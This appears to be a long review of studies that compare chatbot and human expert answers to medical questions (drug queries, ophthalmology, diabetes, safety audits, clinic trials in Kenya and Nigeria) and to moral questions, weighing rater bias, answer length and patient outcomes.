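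Length may still have affected ratings on the forum. The Hannover raters could judge by large differences in content, and their definition of quality favored answers without irrelevant material. Length may matter more when two answers seem about equally sound.

The effort explanation fits better. Krichevsky and colleagues estimated from experience, without timing anyone, that the center's staff typically needed 30 to 120 minutes per answer. Typing 77 words takes much less than 30 minutes, so most of the time presumably went into looking things up, checking them and discussing the draft. The length of an answer is therefore a poor guide to effort, and sorting the forum replies by length could show only part of the effect of effort.

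But greater effort by the physicians explains only half of the change in the scores. Their median was 5, well above the forum physicians' average, while ChatGPT's was about two points below its forum average, which a difference in effort doesn't explain. The Hannover queries were harder, many of them contained terse hospital language, and Krichevsky and colleagues note that ChatGPT was trained mostly on English text. Raters also saw the answers side by side, so a very good answer may have made a mediocre one look worse. The study of inflammatory bowel disease, where only the doctors' ratings differed much from the forum's, is clearer evidence for the effort explanation.

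Krichevsky and colleagues cite a Danish study of another hospital service that got nearly the opposite result. Its evaluators rated GPT-3.5's answers to clinicians' drug questions as equal to or better than the physicians' answers in 39 of 49 cases, and GPT-4's in 48 of 49. The Hannover study is stronger because the Danish evaluators were neither blinded nor independent. Still, the Danish result is a reason not to treat 1.4% as a fixed measure of GPT-3.5's ability.

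### Raters who recognized the chatbot

The blinding in Hannover failed almost completely, with recognition rates of 98.6% to 100%. The raters were also co-authors of the paper. A physician who distrusts chatbots could have chosen the colleague's answer every time without weighing the content. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that this bias may have affected the ratings.

The raters' opinions of chatbots can't account for all the errors, because anyone with a drug reference can check some of them. ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. It called tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, a sedative that might interact with an opioid. It also recommended monitoring newer blood thinners with a clotting test that suits only an older type.

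Two investigators who didn't rate the answers had picked out these errors and the worst ones in the physicians' answers. The physicians' worst errors were omissions. One answer didn't mention that ramipril, a blood pressure drug, can raise potassium to dangerous levels in a patient who is also taking potassium. An omission like that can harm a patient, but it doesn't present the clinician with a false claim, such as that insulin relieves pain.

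The raters also recorded whether they had found any factual error in each answer:

| Rater | Errors in ChatGPT's answers | Errors in physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Resident, 1 year | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Resident, 4 years | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Pharmacologist, 23 years | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The raters often disagreed about which answers contained an error, and knowing the source may have made them check ChatGPT's answers more closely. Even so, the lowest error rate for ChatGPT was almost twice the highest for the physicians.

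The errors justify many of the choices but not all of them. The pharmacologist found no factual error in 31 of ChatGPT's 70 answers, yet preferred the physicians' answer every time. Those 31 answers may have been vague or left out something important, or the pharmacologist may have been reacting to the source. The resident with four years' experience preferred the physicians in 68 cases but gave both sides a median of 5 for quality of language. This is evidence against blanket hostility, because a rater who was simply marking down ChatGPT would probably have marked down its language too.

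### Ophthalmologists at three stages of their careers

Seniority made almost no difference to preferences in Hannover, but it made a large difference when eye doctors judged AMIE, a medical system that Google built on its Gemini models. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025), five ophthalmologists wrote 100 cases that a general ophthalmologist should be able to manage. They wrote a reference answer to each with their reference books open, and a senior colleague reviewed the material. AMIE drafted its own answer, searched the web, criticized the draft and revised it. The researchers then had it rewrite the result as ordinary prose with no mention of AI.

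Nine other ophthalmologists compared the answers: three residents (averaging about 4 years of experience), three fellows training in a subspecialty (about 8 years), and three consultants (about 15 years). One rater from each grade judged each case, which gave 300 comparisons. The table also shows how often the raters' own first diagnosis was correct before they saw AMIE's work. A negative score gap favors the human answer.

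| Raters | Preference rate for AMIE | Score gap | Own first diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 67% | 0.71 | 90% |
| Fellows | 55% | 0.20 | 78% |
| Consultants | 36% | −0.58 | 83% |
| All | 52.7% | 0.11 | 83.7% |

The pooled rate of 52.7% looks like indifference, but residents clearly favored AMIE and consultants clearly favored the human authors.

The raters also scored both answers on five items, and AMIE did better on all of them:

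| Item | AMIE | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses "very appropriate" | 65.7% | 44.7% |
| Probable diagnosis included | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| Suitable, comprehensive investigations | 88.7% | 56.0% |
| Suitable, comprehensive treatments | 82.3% | 54.0% |
| Management plan appropriate or better | 84.7% | 74.4% |

AMIE won only 52.7% of the comparisons despite these large leads, probably partly because of how the items were worded. An answer got full marks for investigations or treatments only if its list was comprehensive, and no item measured whether the answer was concise or had its priorities right. In the feedback, one rater wrote that AMIE tended to offer too many tests and treatments rather than miss any, and others wanted essential tests kept separate from those that could wait.

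The second item also shows a weakness in the scoring. The researchers treated the reference answers as the truth, yet raters found the probable diagnosis in only about 80% of them. The people who wrote them could use any format, so some may not have listed possible diagnoses. If so, part of AMIE's lead came from answering in the format the scoring sheet was designed for.

### What could explain the gradient

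Consultants may see problems that residents miss. After treating thousands of eyes, they know which tests rarely change anything, so they may object to tests that a resident considers thorough. But the consultants had no general advantage in knowledge on these cases. Residents diagnosed them more accurately, perhaps because they practiced general ophthalmology and were closer to their exams, and AMIE's first diagnosis was correct as often as the consultants' (83%). The number of errors the Hannover raters found did not rise steadily with experience either. The pharmacologist found the most errors in ChatGPT's answers, but the resident with one year of experience found more than the resident with four.

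Consultants may also favor their own conventions. Sevgi and colleagues report that consultants preferred the more focused human answers, while residents tended to favor AMIE's comprehensive ones. Senior doctors may expect a colleague to write a short opinion built around one leading diagnosis. Such an opinion may also be better medicine, since needless tests cost money and can raise false alarms. Researchers can't tell from the votes whether consultants preferred the focused answers because they were familiar or because they were better medicine. To find out, they would have to follow patients and see whether AMIE's extra tests caught anything.

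Residents and consultants may need different things from an answer. In their feedback, raters valued AMIE's structure because it helped them remember examinations and check doses outside their usual practice. A complete list is more helpful to a doctor who might forget an item on it, so both groups could be right about which answer was more useful to them.

The raters weren't fully blind to AMIE's work, either. Before comparing the two prose answers to a case, they diagnosed it themselves, read a bullet-point version of AMIE's analysis and could then revise their own answer. AMIE's prose answer contained the same material, so an attentive rater could have recognized it. Recognition might have raised AMIE's ratings among raters whom the analysis had persuaded, but persuasion doesn't account for the gradient, because residents and consultants revised their diagnoses at similar rates (28% and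 26% of cases) while their preference rates were 31 points apart.

Finally, there were only three raters in each grade. Sevgi and colleagues calculated that a gradient this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times, but their test treated the 300 votes as independent, when they came from nine people with their own habits. If two consultants had no preference and the third chose AMIE only 8% of the time, the consultants' rate would be 36%. The raters did differ widely in how often they revised the diagnosis. One did so in 6% of cases and another in 55%.

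A larger group of physicians showed no such gradient, though they judged easier material. Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, asked 52 physicians to rank three answers to questions from the same Reddit forum that Ayers and colleagues had used. GPT-4 beat the forum physicians in 118 of 150 comparisons (78.7%), almost exactly matching the earlier study's result. On a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), the human answers had an average rank of 2.53 overall and 2.62 among the nine raters with more than 15 years in practice.

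Nine people is a small sample, and the researchers did not match questions to the raters' specialties. The result still suggests that seniority alone doesn't turn physicians against AI answers. Seniority may matter only when the question falls within their own field and the human answer is careful.

Subspecialists sometimes prefer AI answers even when they find more errors in them than in human answers. In *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024), subspecialists compared assessments of 204 heart patients by the AI system AMIE and by general cardiologists. They preferred AMIE's assessments on five of ten aspects, including the management plan, and had no clear preference on the other five. They also found clinically significant errors and superfluous content more often in AMIE's assessments, but apparently decided that the rest of the assessment outweighed the errors.

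### Specialists and newer models

In comparisons published in 2026, clinicians rated AI answers anywhere from slightly below careful human work to well above it. None of these studies found anything close to a 99% preference for the human answers, so the Hannover result does not describe current models.

The clearest case of specialists preferring AI answers to those of other specialists is in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Six senior diabetes specialists from British hospitals, each with at least ten years' experience, answered 144 questions that patients might ask about readings from a continuous glucose monitor. GPT-5.1 answered the same questions with access to excerpts from clinical guidelines. The specialists then rated the answers, though never their own. On a 5-point scale, GPT-5.1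 averaged 4.37 and the specialists 3.58. The gap was largest for empathy, at 1.06 points, and was 0.56 points for clinical accuracy.

Length does not appear to explain GPT-5.1's higher scores, although its answers averaged 211 words and the specialists' averaged 73. Guo and colleagues found no significant link between word count and overall quality. Among the specialists' answers, longer ones scored lower for empathy. Individual specialists averaged between 40 and 191 words, and GPT-5.1 tended to score higher than every one of them, including the one who averaged 191.

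Low effort is harder to rule out. The researchers had suggested 150 to 250 words, but the specialists wrote fewer than 75 on average. They had no time limit, but each had to answer 24 questions about invented patients, whereas the Hannover staff were advising on real ones.

The raters could usually tell which answers were GPT-5.1's, and when they guessed the source, they were right 87.5% of the time. They still rated its answers higher, so recognizing an AI answer need not lead specialists to reject it. This slightly weakens the objection to the Hannover study, but attitudes to AI may have changed between the two studies, and several of Guo's co-authors had also written or rated answers.

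Raters flagged a major safety concern in 3 of 432 ratings for GPT-5.1 and the same number for the specialists. They explained their concerns in writing only 23 times, and 20 of those comments were about GPT-5.1. Most of the 20 said that it had misjudged who qualifies for a class of diabetes drugs under National Health Service rules. That mistake could mislead a patient, but it is much subtler than confusing insulin with a painkiller.

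Warmth can explain less of the preference for AI answers when clinicians judge only a list of diagnoses. In *SymptomAI* (2026), clinicians ranked three lists for each of 517 people who had described their symptoms to an AI system. One list came from the system and two from clinicians. The raters knew neither the source of each list nor the true diagnosis. They ranked the AI's list first in just over half of the cases, compared with the third expected by chance. Its lead was largest in the conversations that clinicians considered most informative.

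Human answers did better when people put a lot of effort into them and the researchers controlled the format. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five hospital physicians in Israel submitted 25 real treatment dilemmas. A trained researcher answered each one after searching the medical literature by hand. GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, also answered each one. The team gave all the answers a similar layout, length and style.

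The physicians rated the human answers somewhat higher for reliability, new information and clarity. The median overall score was 4 for both sides, and the difference was not statistically significant. The three advantages could partly be luck, since there were eight ratings and only 25 human answers. GPT-4o and o1 are also old models, and trained researchers wrote the human answers, whereas the Hannover answers came from a specialist service. Still, one would expect this result if effort and presentation had produced much of the AI's lead elsewhere.

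Specialists do favor longer answers when both answers come from capable models. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, recruited 149 American physicians to compare answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence to questions in their own specialties. The study included no human answers. Every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer. GPT-5.5, which wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, came last for accuracy. Longer answers may contain more correct detail, but length evidently confounds specialists' accuracy ratings.

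OpenEvidence came first on every measure. According to JMIR, the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians. Its involvement is more reason to doubt the ranking than the effect of length.

*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), a set of 525 clinical tasks from OpenAI, gave human experts the most generous conditions. Physicians in the relevant specialty wrote answers with unlimited time and web access, but without AI. Becker's Physician Leadership reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that GPT-5.4 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians scored 59.0 and the physicians 43.7. The ordinary version of GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. OpenAI deliberately included many tasks that were difficult for its own recent models, which should have helped the physicians.

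GPT-5.4 produced these scores by judging whether each answer met a list of criteria that physicians had written for the task, so the scores do not measure raters' preferences. Answers over 2,000 characters received a deduction, which limits the reward for padding. But a list of criteria tends to favor answers that cover many points, as it may have done for AMIE, and a specialist who writes three decisive sentences can lose marks for what they left out.

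Newer models have since scored higher on the same tasks. In *InclusionMed*, a November 2026 comparison of medical AI systems, GPT-6 Astra's lowest specialty score was 56.5, in pediatrics, well above the physicians' overall 43.7. Across the ten leading models, the median score was highest for communicating with patients, at 69.1, and lowest for medical calculation, at 47.0. Many of the Hannover queries concerned doses and drug interactions, so a current model's skill at communicating with patients would matter little for them. None of the 2026 studies compares such a model with a staffed drug information service on real queries of that kind.

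## Whether the preferred medical answers are correct and help patients

Researchers can check a medical answer against objective evidence, such as a known diagnosis, a laboratory test or the patient's health two weeks later. The results for AI are mixed. Some AI systems working alone diagnose more accurately than physicians. When people use AI advice, reviewers tend to rate the written results favorably, but trials have not yet shown a clear benefit to patients.

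### Whether laypeople notice inaccurate answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether laypeople can tell accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes" worth 3 points, "maybe" 2 and "no" 1. Answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy, and the other 44% as low accuracy.

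The researchers then showed 96 online participants ten questions each, with one answer per question and no source label. The answers came from a pool of 30 doctors' replies, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate ones. All the ratings except validity are on a 5-point scale:

| | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
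| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfying | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Easy to understand | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rated even the inaccurate AI answers at least as highly as the doctors' replies. They rated the accurate AI answers only slightly higher than the inaccurate ones. If the trust ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen accurate AI answer would get a higher trust rating than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 56% of the time.

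Clear writing may explain these ratings. The gap between the AI and the doctors was widest for ease of understanding, and some of the doctors' replies contained typing errors and half-finished sentences. Length can't explain the ratings, because the doctors' replies were slightly longer (47 words on average, against 44 and 40 for the AI's). In one example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 wrote a single smooth sentence saying that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to.

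An answer could be labeled "low accuracy" even if no physician had called it wrong, because one "yes" and three "maybes" gave a score of 9, which fell in that group. The physicians also knew that they were judging AI answers. Three of them later rated the doctors' replies too, again knowing the source, and scored the AI's answers significantly lower for accuracy than the doctors'. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. The 44% may therefore be too high. But a general distrust of AI would lower all the AI's scores and still leave its better answers ahead of its worse ones, so it remains a concern that laypeople saw little difference between the two groups.

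In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, physicians flagged 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers as potentially harmful. Patients found the flagged answers just as useful and empathetic as the rest, while physicians scored them much lower for usefulness and correctness. However, three physicians judged each answer, and in 15 of the 16 cases only one of them flagged it.

### How often physicians find chatbot answers unsafe

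In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues asked four chatbots 222 questions in late 2024. Physicians judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called an answer problematic if it was worse than what a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write, and unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

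Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fewest problematic answers (21.6%), followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash (27.5%), GPT-4o (31.5%) and Llama 3.1 (43.2%). The physicians judged 5.0% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13.1% of Llama's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's. Several answers recommended water for babies without warning that it can kill a young infant. According to one Gemini answer, a mother with herpes could bottle-feed her baby milk from the affected breast, which could pass on an infection that is often fatal in infants.

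The same physicians also rated each answer from 1 to 5, but these ratings were only loosely related to safety. GPT-4o averaged 3.75 and Llama 3.38, a statistically significant difference, yet the two gave unsafe answers about equally often. An answer can be clear, well organized and mostly right and still contain one dangerous line. Such lines barely affect an average rating, but a patient's chance of getting one grows with each question. If every answer carried the same independent risk, someone who asked 20 such questions would have a 64% chance of at least one unsafe answer at Claude's rate, and about 95% at GPT-4o's.

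These rates depend on a strict standard and on very short questions. Draelos and colleagues used questions that people type into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", whereas Ayers and colleagues used much longer forum posts. The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient's history. For example, the right advice about bleeding in pregnancy depends on how far along the pregnancy is. A good physician would ask, but all four chatbots did badly because none of them took this into account.

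Draelos and colleagues did not include human answers for comparison. They argue that physicians give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time because they know the patient and can see the medical record. That is plausible for a patient's own doctor, but they did not test it, and it may not hold for a doctor who is answering a one-line question from a stranger. In the diabetes study by Guo and colleagues, raters flagged major safety concerns equally rarely in GPT-5.1's answers and specialists' answers.

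Other safety studies have found similar figures. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, five chatbots gave 300 answers about painful nerve damage from diabetes. Reviewers classed 28 of the answers as unsafe or potentially unsafe, but only six of the problems as major. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* reports that 16 of 150 answers about mouth ulcers were potentially unsafe.

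Newer models have not always been safer. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes an exercise in which clinicians, students and engineers tried to provoke bad answers. They judged 25.8% of GPT-3.5's answers inappropriate, compared with 16.0% of GPT-4's and 20.4% of the later GPT-4o's. Because the prompts were adversarial, the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, and the order of the models is more informative.

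Reviewers' agreement about safety also varies. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for safety in the mouth ulcer study. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, clinicians in Nigeria rated health workers' replies as safer when a GPT model had helped, but their agreement on safety was only 0.44 to 0.50, lower than for the other qualities they rated. A small lead in rated safety may therefore depend on which reviewers did the rating.

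A warm tone might hide errors. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026), a review of 286 studies, reports that answers rated more empathetic sometimes agreed less with scientific consensus and had more potential for harm. The claim rests on one exploratory study, in which a panel of anesthesiologists compared ChatGPT's answers with those of a single anesthesiologist. That study shows that a more empathetic answer can be more dangerous, but it doesn't show that this is common, and one anesthesiologist may not represent human experts well.

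In 184 of the reviewed studies, researchers assessed the chatbot's output, usually after writing the prompts themselves. Only seven studies documented people using a chatbot of their own accord.

### Where users lose the benefit

A correct answer helps only if the user gets it and acts on it. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomized study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, in which members of the public worked through medical scenarios with chatbots. According to Hi-News.ru's *Почему ИИ не подскажет вам правильный диагноз, хотя знает больше врачей* (2026), a Russian popular-science article, people who used chatbots to interpret symptoms did no better than people without them, even though such models outscore most doctors on medical exams. The article attributes this to how people and chatbots communicate, not to gaps in the models' knowledge.

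Blinded comparisons leave out nearly all of that conversation, because the question is already written and the rater only has to read and judge the answer. A real user has to mention the facts that matter, the chatbot has to interpret them correctly, and the user then has to pick the right suggestion from several. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. As an invented example, suppose that users mention the key facts 70% of the time, that the chatbot then names the right condition 90% of the time, and that users then recognize it as the right one 60% of the time. Only 38% of users would end up with the right condition. A better model may help so little because even a perfect chatbot would raise that total only to 42%.

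Some evidence suggests that the benefit of a chatbot's medical knowledge can be lost both during the conversation and afterwards. Draelos and colleagues note that patients leave out important details, that typing errors make chatbots' answers worse, and that chatbots tend to answer at once instead of asking questions. In a survey covered by Wang and colleagues, people said they were less likely to cross-check or act on advice from a chatbot than information they found through a search engine. Not acting on the advice protects people from bad answers, but it also keeps them from benefiting from good ones.

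### Evidence of better diagnosis

AI does much better when it runs the consultation itself. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version of Google's AMIE, built on the PaLM 2 model, on 159 invented cases, each with a known diagnosis. Trained actors played each patient in two text chats of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with one of 20 primary care physicians. The order was random, and the actors weren't told which was which. AMIE and the physician each then wrote a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a treatment plan.

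Three specialists in the relevant field assessed each case without knowing whether the answers came from AMIE or a physician. Unlike most raters in blinded comparisons, they were given the correct diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses was significantly more likely than the physicians' to contain the correct one, whether the researchers counted only the first entry or up to the first ten. AMIE usually listed more conditions than the physicians, who averaged 5.4, and a longer list is more likely to include the right answer. But list length can't explain AMIE's lead when only the first entry counted.

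AMIE's diagnoses could have been more accurate than the physicians' because it asked better questions or because it interpreted the answers better. The researchers had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of the physicians' conversations. It was about as accurate as it had been with its own conversations, and more accurate than the physicians. So the physicians had gathered the necessary facts but interpreted them less well. An automated grader scored this comparison, though its results had closely matched the specialists' elsewhere. The result is some of the clearest evidence that an AI's advantage can lie in its judgment, because tone doesn't affect whether a diagnosis is correct.

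The ratings of the conversations are harder to interpret. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 qualities. They saw no significant difference on the other two, which both bear directly on safety: avoiding made-up statements and giving appropriate advice to seek further care. The actors rated AMIE higher on 25 of 26 qualities, including empathy. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE wrote longer and more structured messages, which may have made it seem to have spent more time on them. The physicians were also not used to consulting by live text chat.

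The setup also avoided the difficulties that Bean and colleagues found. The actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners working from a script. AMIE asked the questions, and no patient had to choose among its suggestions. In separate simulations, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had poor English. Nearly all the cases involved a disease, while much of primary care is ruling disease out.

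*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* later extended the test to several visits per patient. AMIE's plans were no worse overall than those of primary care physicians. They were more appropriate at the first visit, but the physicians caught up at later visits, perhaps because test results and repeated contact gave both more information.

OpenAI's HealthBench covers a wider range of advice. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build a set of 5,000 health conversations, with written criteria for judging the replies. An appealing style has less effect on this kind of scoring than on a rater who is asked which answer is better, because each criterion concerns a specific point that the reply should or should not contain. In a paper on their trial of an AI assistant, researchers from OpenAI and a Kenyan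 clinic network list HealthBench among the tests on which leading models now often outperform physicians. GPT-5.4 also outscored physicians on HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench.

HealthBench also has weaknesses as a test of safety. Leading models doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information. Physicians can't list every possible mistake in advance, and Draelos and colleagues note that an answer loses marks for unsafe advice only if a physician listed that particular mistake.

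### What happened to patients in clinics

The Kenyan trial is the largest test of whether good AI advice improves care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, provide most of the care there. About half of them had a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to check their notes as they typed. It showed a green mark if all seemed well, a yellow one for moderate concerns, and a red alert for serious problems, which the clinician had to read before going on.

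Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult, or about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These effects are large partly because errors were common without AI Consult. The figures imply diagnostic errors in roughly a third of those visits and treatment errors in more than half. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the same visits, it found 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, so an AI judge may rate AI-assisted work more favorably than physicians do.

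In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance.

A stricter trial followed at the same clinics, again with GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026). In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome, treatment failure as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

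Before adjustment, treatment failed slightly less often in the control group, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The trial therefore did not show a benefit, but it did not rule out a useful one. Only 2% of patients failed treatment, so there were few failures to compare even with 9,000 patients.

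Two weeks is also too short to detect some benefits. A clinical officer told Michigan Public that AI Consult helped her catch a baby's heart murmur she would normally have missed, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. Catching the defect early could greatly help that child without changing the count of treatment failures.

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that expert reviewers would judge the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research center involved in the trial, presents this as an improvement in clinicians' decisions. Yet the researchers found no clear difference in the prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure.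 Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but if decisions had improved, one would expect to see it there as well as in the notes. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

The effect may have been weak partly because clinicians often did not take the advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel judged the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified 71.6% of the time. As in the study by Bean and colleagues, much of the potential benefit seems to have been lost after the AI had given a reasonable answer.

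### When reviewers have never seen the patient

A smaller trial in Nigeria suggests another reason why notes can improve more than care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics examined patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which one the AI had influenced. Three academic physicians also compared some of the plans from the written notes alone.

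The academics preferred the plans revised with AI, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results supported the physicians' assessment. After the AI's feedback, health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but they added tests for urinary infections and anemia that came back negative. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

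Abaluck and colleagues point out that someone who reads a record can judge whether it is consistent, but not what the health worker failed to notice or write down. An AI that reads the same record has the same limitation, but it can make the plan fit the notes, which a reviewer of the notes will reward. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians', so missing information was only part of the problem.

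The advice was weaker than in Kenya. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. Health workers accepted about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the helpful ones, yet they overwhelmingly said the feedback was useful. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard because physicians make mistakes, and the health workers were seeing many patients they would normally have referred. Neither point explains why the laboratory results did not improve.

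### What raters need in order to judge correctness

Across these studies, ratings agreed with an independent check in some cases and not in others:

| Study | AI model | What raters preferred | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | GPT-3 | Laypeople rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' replies | Physicians had doubts about the accuracy of those answers |
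| Draelos and colleagues | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 | Physicians rated GPT-4o's answers higher | Both gave unsafe answers about equally often |
| Tu and colleagues | AMIE, built on PaLM 2 | Specialists preferred AMIE's consultations | AMIE made more correct diagnoses |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Experts preferred notes written with AI | No clear change in treatment failure |
| Abaluck and colleagues | A language model tested in 2025 | Academics preferred plans revised with AI | Little or no gain in examinations or laboratory tests |

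Raters did best when they knew the right answer and had all the relevant information in the text, as the specialists who judged AMIE did. The hospital raters in the study by Krichevsky and colleagues had no answer key, but they knew the field well enough to find many errors in ChatGPT 3.5's answers. Laypeople usually lack that knowledge, so they have trouble telling a clear, confident error from a fact. Expertise doesn't help much when the text leaves out a necessary fact about the patient, as the Nigerian academics' ratings show.

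By these standards, the forum study was a middling test, because its clinicians had no answer key and saw only what the person asking had posted. Their preference for ChatGPT is decent evidence that its answers contained no glaring errors, but weaker evidence that following them would have left patients better off.

Newer models should give correct advice more often, but the trials suggest that this alone may not be enough to help patients. GPT-4o's advice in the Kenyan red alerts was already mostly sound, so a better model would have had limited room to improve it. Clinicians ignored or only partly followed most of that advice. A model could help more by drawing out facts that people forget to mention, as AMIE did with actors.

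Researchers have begun to test this with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE took histories from people with urgent complaints at a primary care clinic and suggested possible diagnoses while physicians watched. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians did not have to stop any of the 98 conversations on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With so few conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether these patients fared better than they would have if a physician had asked the questions.

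## GPT models and the New York Times ethics columnist

Researchers who compare AI and human answers to moral questions depend on raters' opinions even more than those who compare medical answers, because no laboratory test can show whether, for example, a man should tell his spouse about a secret trust fund. Three of the main studies used OpenAI's GPT models. In one, undergraduates wrote the human answers. In the other two, the human answers came from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column.

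### Moral explanations by GPT-4 and undergraduates

Aharoni and colleagues asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five were moral offenses, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint. The other five only broke a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained assistants selected the best student answer for each act. The researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions and kept its first answer to each.

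GPT-4 initially wrote much more than the students, so the researchers limited it to 600 characters. Its answers then averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers. The researchers also corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and deleted phrases such as "in my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers.

The 286 American adults who remained after exclusions compared the answers on ten qualities, choosing one answer or saying that they had no preference. Across ten pairs, the average rater chose GPT-4's answer as the more intelligent about three more times than the student's. GPT-4 led by about two pairs on which answer raters agreed with more, and by one to one and a half pairs on trustworthiness, virtue and fairness. If nobody had answered "no preference", a lead of two pairs would mean that raters preferred GPT-4 in 60% of pairs. The two tied on compassion,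 so warmth can't explain this preference, though it might explain some of the preferences in the medical studies.

At this stage the raters didn't know that an AI was involved. When the researchers asked who had written the answers, seven people guessed a machine, while 153 said undergraduates. The blinding was better than in the medical studies whose raters knew that a chatbot had written one of the answers, so prejudice for or against AI is unlikely to have caused the result.

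The researchers then told raters that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Raters chose correctly about 71% of the time on average, and 80.1% of them were right in more than half of the pairs. Most said that the two sources had differed in word choice and length, but they gave these reasons only after learning that an AI had taken part. They may not have noticed these differences while judging quality.

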